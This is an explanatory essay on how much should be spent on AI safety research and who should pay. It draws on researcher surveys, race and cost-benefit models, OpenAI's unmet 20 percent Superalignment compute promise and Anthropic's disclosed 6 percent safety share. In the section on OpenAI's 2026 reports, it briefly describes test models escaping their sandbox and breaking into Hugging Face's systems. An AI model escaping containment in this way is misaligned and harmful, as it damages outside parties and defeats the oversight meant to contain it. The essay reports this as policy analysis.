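AI Impacts came close to this with another set of questions. It summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system could do great damage by pursuing a badly specified objective. It then asked how important the problem was and how valuable it would be to work on it today, compared with other problems in AI.

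| Answer on Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% |
| Less valuable | 63% | 40% |

In 2022, 68 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but only 27 percent thought this particular safety problem was a better use of effort than other work in AI. Grace and colleagues report a similar pattern for 2023. Most respondents called the problem at least very important, and most thought it harder than other problems, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on.

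The comparison is imperfect because Russell's problem is only one part of safety research as AI Impacts defines it. A respondent might rank it low and still want much more work on interpreting models. Some may also have thought the problem was important but that it was too early to work on it, an objection Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have made. Even so, support fell sharply when respondents had to compare safety work with something else they valued, and anyone setting a budget has to make that comparison.

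The respondents also thought that money matters for capability research. In 2022 AI Impacts asked them to imagine that AI research had received half as much funding over the previous decade, and the median respondent estimated there would have been 35 percent less progress. They therefore had some idea of how much moving money away from capabilities might slow progress. AI Impacts did not ask how much progress they would trade for better safety research, which would have been the most useful question for a funder.

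### Whether researchers want to slow down

Dario Amodei has argued that safety research needs time as well as money, but AI researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether slower progress would be better. AI Impacts asked them which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35 percent, including 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 27 percent chose the current speed and 39 percent chose faster progress.

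If both sets of answers represent the same population, at least half of the researchers who wanted more safety research did not prefer slower progress. A proposal to spend more on safety could therefore have had much wider support among researchers than one to slow progress. That may have changed since then, because AI progress has become much faster.

### Specialists on what to fund

Two newer surveys asked smaller groups of experts about priorities within the field. The 2025 *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They scored areas for importance and for tractability, meaning how likely more work is to lead to progress. The tractability score helps funders avoid spending more on important problems that nobody can make progress on. Each specialist rated only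 some of the survey's 105 areas, so the scores for any one area come from fewer than 53 people.

The full report, *Expert Survey* (2025), calls funding for this research "inadequate relative to the scale and urgency of the problem". IAPS gives this as part of its reason for doing the survey, not as a finding. The ratings can help a funder divide a safety budget, but not decide how large it should be.

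*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It reports a Delphi study of which AI risks deserve priority, with 272 experts from many countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the group thinks. A high rank for a risk is some reason to study it, but a law or a change in how companies use AI might reduce it more cheaply than research would.

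*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of American national security professionals, ranging from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, that weighed safety against global leadership in AI. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing that leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The result suggests that many of these professionals would give up some American advantage for greater safety, but they might want that safety to come from treaties, regulation or a slower pace rather than from research.

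### The public

Polls of the public contain much less about research budgets. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70 percent agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The match with the 70 percent of researchers is a coincidence, because the voters were answering a different question. YouGov's statement mentions only extinction, not research or spending, so someone who wanted to ban advanced AI could agree with it as readily as someone who wanted to double laboratories' safety budgets. Support also varies a good deal between groups. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed.

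## Economic models of how much to spend and who should pay

Surveys can show that people want more safety research, but not how much a company or government should fund. Economists try to estimate that amount by comparing the cost of a little more safety work with the harm it would prevent. They also study how externalities change what a company is willing to spend.

### What a company leaves out

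Suppose a company can buy safety research in blocks of $100 million. The first block deals with the worst problems and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, and each further block prevents less. The company would bear a fifth of any harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and outsiders would bear the rest.

| Block of research ($100 million each) | Harm prevented | Company's part of the benefit |
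|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| Second | $400 million | $80 million |
| Third | $200 million | $40 million |
| Fourth | $120 million | $24 million |
| Fifth | $60 million | $12 million |

Society gains from each of the first four $100 million blocks, because each prevents more harm than it costs. The company gains only from the first, so it spends $100 million when society would want $400 million. The three blocks it doesn't buy would prevent $720 million of harm for $300 million. The company can underspend in this way even if its managers calculate correctly. If courts made it bear 60 percent of the harm, it would buy three blocks.

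The gap is smaller for safety work that customers will pay for, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier companies neglect research on possible catastrophes, citing a growing number of stories about companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories suggest that companies invest too little, but they don't show how large the shortfall is. The article also allows that a company desperate to win could invest too much in safety research if it offered better returns than other research.

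### What a rival changes

A rival changes this calculation if the first company to release the next model earns an extra $5 billion. Buying the first block of safety research delays the company's release a little and lowers its chance of being first by 3 percentage points, an expected loss of $150 million. The block now costs $250 million in all and returns $200 million, so the company doesn't buy it. If both companies bought the block, neither would fall behind, and each would again pay $100 million for a return of $200 million. Both would be better off, but neither has a reason to buy the block first.

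*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such a race could go. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

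If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the teams choose their safety level as follows:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
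4. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, they choose full safety.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows anyone's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everyone knows everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
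| Enmity 0.5, everyone knows everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know about each other's progress, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind will take more risk to stay ahead. This complicates proposals for companies to publish how they divide their compute, since the figures might also show how close the race is.

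These results depend on the assumptions that less safety always means more speed and that only the winner's safety matters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, changes the second assumption. If a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a catastrophe, then in some cases the only stable outcome is for both sides to pause. The 2013 model also treats safety as a precaution that each team takes with its own system. But rivals can use published safety research too, and the team that paid for it may fall less far behind.

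*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats the question more directly as one of budgets. Companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, and each divides a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed.

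When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do the company more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an investment-timing model instead, and also finds conditions under which companies invest as fast as possible at an expected loss. It calls these conditions the "suicide region".

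In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that rival companies may release a technology too early when being first is profitable, but may also wait so that someone else takes the risk of trying it. Whether companies race therefore depends on how much the first mover gains.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as the race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Their unsafe choices depended partly on their taste for risk, but also on early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind. Companies have lawyers, directors and years to think, so the experiment is better evidence for the models' psychological assumptions than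 for their numbers.

### Jones's calculation

Race models show the direction of the incentives, but they don't estimate how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and tries to calculate how much of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that the AI kills everyone. His main case gives no weight to future generations, so people pay only to protect their own lives.

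US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Society should keep spending until the last dollar's worth of consumption it gives up is worth as much as the risk that dollar removes. Jones writes this condition as

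*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the risk itself. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Since the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. With *η* = 0.01 and *δ* = 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones considers these values low.

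For a fuller answer he needs to say how the risk falls as spending grows. He assumes that money can remove only part of it, *φ*, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a fraction *ξ* of that part. If society has spent *G* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

(1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀(1 − *ξ*)^*G*,

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending. In the main case *δ*₀ is 1 percent, and *φ* and *ξ* are both one half. The first year's worth of GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, the second lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money can lower it below 0.5 percent. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that people discount the future by 1 percent a year.

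With these inputs, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. That adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, and it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

| Input | Main case | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
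| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Fraction of that part removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

The best share to spend on safety falls when safety work becomes much more effective, because society then needs less of it. Giving some weight to as many future people as are alive now raises the share to 29.5 percent.

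The table makes the answer look steadier than it is. Jones shows that society should spend nothing at all if

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the risk that money can remove, in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best share would drop from 15.8 percent to zero. The same happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

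Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from ranges around the main case. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Jones chose the ranges and made every value within them equally likely, so these percentages depend on his assumptions and are not the odds that a given amount of spending is right. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

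Other economic work also supports large sums. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that even if the risk is very low, it would be worth giving up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate it completely, though nobody can offer complete safety. They also call underinvestment in safety research "colossal", partly because only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI papers are about safety. But the two percentages are of very different totals, and comparing them doesn't show that research could eliminate the risk.

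All these calculations also depend on an estimate of the risk. Jones's 1 percent is well below the median of 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, so he could easily have chosen a higher figure. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes misaligned AI would cause harm, and argues that economists should ask what incentives a very powerful AI would have to help or harm people. If those incentives turned out to be benign, *δ*₀ could be very small.

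The 15.8 percent of GDP would include economic activity lost by slowing AI down, so it shouldn't be read as a budget for safety research. Jones's main comparison is with Covid-19, when the United States "spent" about 4 percent of GDP, mostly in lost economic activity, against a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. That is still about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. In an interview with Gilson (2026), published by Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

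Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's core conclusion hard to dispute given experts' forecasts, but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. National governments would be a natural choice, with each paying in proportion to its economy. But they would face the company's problem on a larger scale, because safety research paid for by one country also protects the others. A small country could spend a sixth of its income on this research and add very little to the world's total, so it could reasonably decide to leave the job to the United States.

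### A tax on AI chips

At the end of his paper, Jones raises the idea of taxing GPUs to fund safety research, but he proposes no rate and doesn't model the effects. The tax is attractive because it would make computing power more expensive for the companies that create the risk and pay for some of the safety research they neglect. For example, if chip sales were $400 billion a year and the tax didn't reduce them, a 25 percent rate would raise $100 billion a year.

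Such a tax also avoids part of the relabelling problem with fixed safety shares, because a government only has to count chips to collect it. Someone still has to decide what counts as safety research when handing out the money, but that would be a funder choosing among applicants rather than a company describing its own projects.

A tax on chips is only loosely related to the harm. The tax would be the same for a chip used to test a model for dangerous behavior as for one used to make the model stronger, unless the government gave a rebate for testing, which would require it to classify projects after all. Companies could also put their chips in countries without the tax. Gan's paper on compute allocation cites work by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

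In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They can also lower the risk of catastrophe, but only when the number of companies in the race is below the critical number, because each company can then put more into safety as well as speed. In that case, a chip tax would make the companies' own systems more dangerous, and the research it funded would have to more than offset that increase to reduce the overall risk.

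Liability is the main alternative in these models. It makes the company bear more of the harm, as when its share rose from 20 to 60 percent in the opening example. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the same failures would cause smaller disasters too, so a developer afraid of paying for those would be less likely to cause the largest. Liability could be a good deterrent, but it would raise no money for university researchers.

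### Dividing one company's compute

A company needs chips for safety research, regardless of how it funds the work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models whether those chips should come from serving customers or from capability research. He starts from a split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research extends it by only about four months, partly because the company's compute keeps growing, so it has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

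Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage. If safety gets a share *s* of compute, the company learns at a speed of

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%),

compared with its speed at the start. Half the learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

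Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and this part grows with time. The rest comes from training each stronger model. Gan adds these dangers into a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), not the enmity variable in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The 75 percent probability used for full speed corresponds to *H* = 1.39.

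A regulator then looks for the lowest-risk division in which customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff and no stage of capability arrives more than 12 months late.

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, while taking it from customers causes no delay. Taking it from capability research also removes 25 percent more danger, because knowledge has longer to accumulate before the most dangerous stages. But customers then wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research frees up when the takeoff ends.

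Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, their share of compute would jump to 95 percent at the end, and a delay would deprive them of a lot of service. Taking compute from customers would then remove 0.084 of danger per unit of lost service, against 0.062 for capability research. If customers could use none of the freed chips, their share would stay at 45 percent, and a delay would deprive them of much less. Taking compute from capability research would then remove 0.111 per unit.

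The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. Gan calculates it by comparing the service customers receive just before and just after the takeoff ends. With the extra safety research in place, customers have 35.2 percent of compute before the end. The value of service in the model is proportional to the square root of compute, so raising their share to 63.5 percent makes service 34 percent more valuable. If completing the takeoff would raise the value of service by less than that, the compute for the extra safety research should come from capability research, and if by more, it should come from customers' share.

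| Division of compute | Capability | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| More safety throughout, paid for by customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Most of the extra safety early, paid for by customers | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

Early spending does better because knowledge gained in the first months protects the company through all the later stages, and because customers lose less from the spending when compute is scarce and models are weak than they would near the end.

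All of these probabilities depend on an assumed starting risk, so none of them is an estimate. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan also runs the model from a starting risk of 25 percent, which the best customer-funded plan lowers to 14 percent. The model's contribution is the reduction in *H*, which is about half in both cases.

The advice about who should pay is also uncertain, despite the precise threshold of 63.5 percent. If capability research starts with more than that share of a company's compute, it should give some up regardless of how much service customers can use. Published accounts and estimates put leading developers on both sides of the threshold. The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for language models, which suggest that it loses value fast. Taking compute from capability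 research would then sacrifice much less value than taking it from customer service. In the long run, customers may find more uses for cheap AI, so the estimates may not hold.

When the service loss exceeds about 30 percent, compute for safety should come from capability research regardless of what is in the accounts, because customers have so little compute left that taking more would harm them too much. At a loss of 69 percent, the best plan that also slows capability research lowers the risk to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent if all the compute comes from customers.

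Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because an AI that people still control helps to align its successors. In one variation where the danger continues, a plan with the same 11.5 percent limit leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

### Adding rivals to Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies, rather than a single regulated one, in the same takeoff. Each company gains by finishing first and considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, chosen for their joint benefit, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1 percent.

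The most relevant result for research budgets is that requiring every company to put 25 percent of its compute into safety while the race goes on lowers the probability only to 53.6 percent. That seems to contradict the other paper, where slowing capability research added less than a percentage point to what more safety research achieved. The results differ because the model with one company limits customers' losses, which rules out a long slowdown, while the race model doesn't count those losses, so the companies can take almost six years.

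A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. In a somewhat more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off.

Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every company published its capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two results concern different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, while getting all of the rival's discoveries leaves it no lead to protect. Real companies publish late and keep a good deal secret, so their situation is probably closer to the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

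Gan's model assumes that racing companies choose to put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. Gan set the strength of competition to produce that figure rather than measuring it. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces that figure, and the calculation doesn't work.

### How much risk safety work removes

All the spending figures in these models depend on how much danger a unit of safety work removes, and the two main models differ widely on this. In Jones's main case, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion for the United States, lowers the risk by a quarter. In Gan's, one year of safety research on 5 percent of one company's compute lowers the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. These results aren't fully comparable, because Jones includes deliberate misuse and Gan considers only loss of control. Still, a year of Gan's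 safety research would cost a tiny fraction of GDP.

Neither figure comes from observing safety research. Jones picked the middle of a range from 0 to 99 percent, and he says in his slides that the simple version of his argument is incomplete without an estimate of how effective the spending is. Gan worked backward from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a system of safety cases would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated the system as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and calculated how fast safety research would have to progress to produce that reduction. The model's figure for the value of research is therefore derived from a forecasting group's guess about the effect of a regulation. Gan says that matching the guess does not validate the returns to safety compute.

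Better evidence would be hard to get. Economists can estimate how many lives seat belts save because there are records of many crashes, with and without them. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. A developer can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test before and after a change in its training, but can't translate the result into a change in the probability of catastrophe without knowing how well the test predicts one. Gan wants to measure how much particular safety work reduces the danger that assessors see, and warns against using counts of papers or test scores instead.

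Some decisions don't require a good estimate of how well safety research works. Gan modeled 13 versions of how it might work and calculated how much risk a regulator would add by fixing the division of compute without knowing which version was true. When customers' losses were limited to 11.5 percent, this added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the ten versions where safety work didn't also advance capabilities. In the other three, it could add up to 5.9 points, because the regulator could have devoted more compute to safety research within the same limit. So if society has already decided how much to give up, finding out which safety projects also make models stronger may be more useful than a better estimate of how well safety research works. Society would still need that estimate to decide how much to give up.

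## What AI companies have promised and disclosed about safety spending

Companies have published few figures on how they divide their compute, so economists have to make assumptions. The two percentages that come up most often in arguments about safety spending are the 20 percent OpenAI promised in July 2023 and the 6 percent Anthropic reported in September 2026. Comparing them can't show which company does more on safety, because OpenAI's figure was a share of the compute it had obtained by a certain date, while Anthropic's was a share of the compute it used for research in a single week.

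### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made its promise when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that researcher's work. The plan's need for compute probably explains why the company promised chips rather than money or staff.

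OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, for work on aligning superintelligent AI. The 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023, so anything secured later did not add to the promise. Some readers assumed that "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise considerably larger. OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem, not just for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

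The schedule was just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

OpenAI's later growth shows how much this matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the company's own figures for its computing capacity, measured by the electrical power its chips can draw. Suppose OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts by July 2023, the amount it was using at the end of that year, and kept the promised share running from then on.

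| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | about 1.9 GW |
| Share for alignment, if the promise meant 20% every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Share for alignment, if it meant 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in 2025 with about 2 percent of its capacity. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the share of actual computing would have been even smaller. A promise of 20 percent of all compute would have required 0.38 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than nine times as much.

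### What the Superalignment team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team, and all of them said it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in some of the decisions.

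Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They also disagreed about the cause. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then lost much of his influence after Altman returned. Another said the shortage had existed since the team began. But Leike, who was in a position to know, made a similar complaint under his own name. We can also rule out the most innocent explanation, that 25 people had no use for so much compute, because the team kept asking for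 more chips.

The evidence about OpenAI as a whole is weaker, because other teams might have used some compute on aligning superintelligent AI, which would have counted under the wording of the promise. Nobody has published a figure for that compute. It seems unlikely to have made up the shortfall, since OpenAI had described the Superalignment team as its main effort.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike on social media. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theorizing about much later ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes include no figure for compute.

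At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in its leadership to handle very capable AI responsibly. He later founded the AI Futures Project, whose members have written the most detailed proposals for checking how companies use their compute.

The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise. The company has grown so much that keeping it would now take a fairly small share of its resources. But OpenAI never published a schedule, a definition or a running total, so outsiders would have no way to tell whether it had kept the promise.

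### What OpenAI reports in 2026

In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a system OpenAI had introduced to monitor its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

Two events led to the change. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. Then on August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest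 planned training run on hold.

Monitoring does not replace the research OpenAI promised in 2023, which was on a problem nobody had solved. Monitoring uses compute to run today's systems more safely. The two percentages are also shares of different totals. If covered work takes 100 chip-hours and monitoring takes another 20, monitoring is one-sixth of the combined 120. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring would take just under 5 percent of the total. OpenAI also gives grants to outside safety researchers, but from a separate budget.

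On September 6, OpenAI released more information in *Research acceleration* (2026), which is mostly about how much its researchers use AI agents but includes some figures on compute. Citing these figures, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the compute allocated to one model fell by 59.2 percent after OpenAI restricted work on it, while the total allocation barely changed.

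The chips must therefore have gone to other work. That work may have included safety research, but it could equally have been experiments for another model. A company can make a real sacrifice on one project without cutting its capability research much, and only a breakdown of the total would show how much it had cut.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down together, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley writes that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could take the same measurements.

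Anthropic estimated from its chip use between July 13 and July 20 that safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The estimate depends on what the company classes as safety work.

One week may not be representative, because training runs are large and irregular. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a week, 6 of them for safety. A training run that took 30 units then ends, and the company uses those chips to serve customers for a week. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6 percent to 8.6 percent (6 units out of 70), although the safety team has done nothing differently. A company that wanted a flattering number could pick such a week. Anthropic may well have picked an ordinary one, but readers would need a year of weekly figures to be sure.

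Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs less compute than training may matter less as AI agents do more of the research. According to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, Anthropic found that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. When agents write the code, run the experiments and read the results, much of the labor is compute. A safety team could then double its output by running more agents without hiring anyone, so its share of compute would be a better measure than its share of staff.

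It is also unclear whether the 6 percent includes compute used for monitoring. In August, Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by its agents before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. If the 6 percent includes this monitoring, less than 6 percent goes to research. If not, the company's total safety effort is larger than 6 percent.

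Outsiders may eventually be able to check figures such as these. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor them from inside the company, with about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if the leading companies agree to slow down, which fits the economists' view that a company's safety spending depends partly on its rivals.

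### From research compute to all compute

Safety work's share of R&D compute is larger than its share of total compute, which equals the first share multiplied by the fraction of total compute that goes to research and development. If that fraction is *f*, Anthropic's safety work took 6% × *f* of the company's total compute.

Anthropic's IPO filing helps put a dollar figure on this. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The value of *f* has to be assumed. In the table, 55 percent is the starting point in Gan's model of a frontier company, 68 percent comes from a hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's proposal, and 40 percent represents a company that serves more customers.

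| R&D as a share of all compute | Safety as a share of all compute | Safety's part of $8.945 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% | $215 million |
| 55% | 3.3% | $295 million |
| 68% | 4.1% | $365 million |

These are rough figures. The expense is for January to June, while the 6 percent is from one week in July. The expense covers infrastructure as well as chip time, and a chip-hour can cost much more under a short contract than a long one. If safety researchers mostly used older, cheaper chips, the true cost would be lower.

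Still, the conversion helps with comparisons. The AI Futures Project has proposed that at least 25 percent of all compute go to safety. On these assumptions, Anthropic would have to multiply its share by between six and ten to reach that minimum, whereas comparing 25 with 6 directly would suggest a factor of about four.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that fails.

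Mowshowitz wants AI companies to do far more about catastrophic risk, and he was probably looking for a stronger statement than any prospectus contains. Companies write prospectuses under the threat of lawsuits from disappointed investors, so they have a reason not to promise costly things. The same threat makes the prospectus useful evidence, because a company that had decided to devote a fixed share of its compute to safety would have good reason to warn investors about it.

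He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. If 3.3 percent of that went to safety research, it would come to about $26 billion over the life of the contracts. A small share can therefore pay for a very large programme, though capability research would get many times more.

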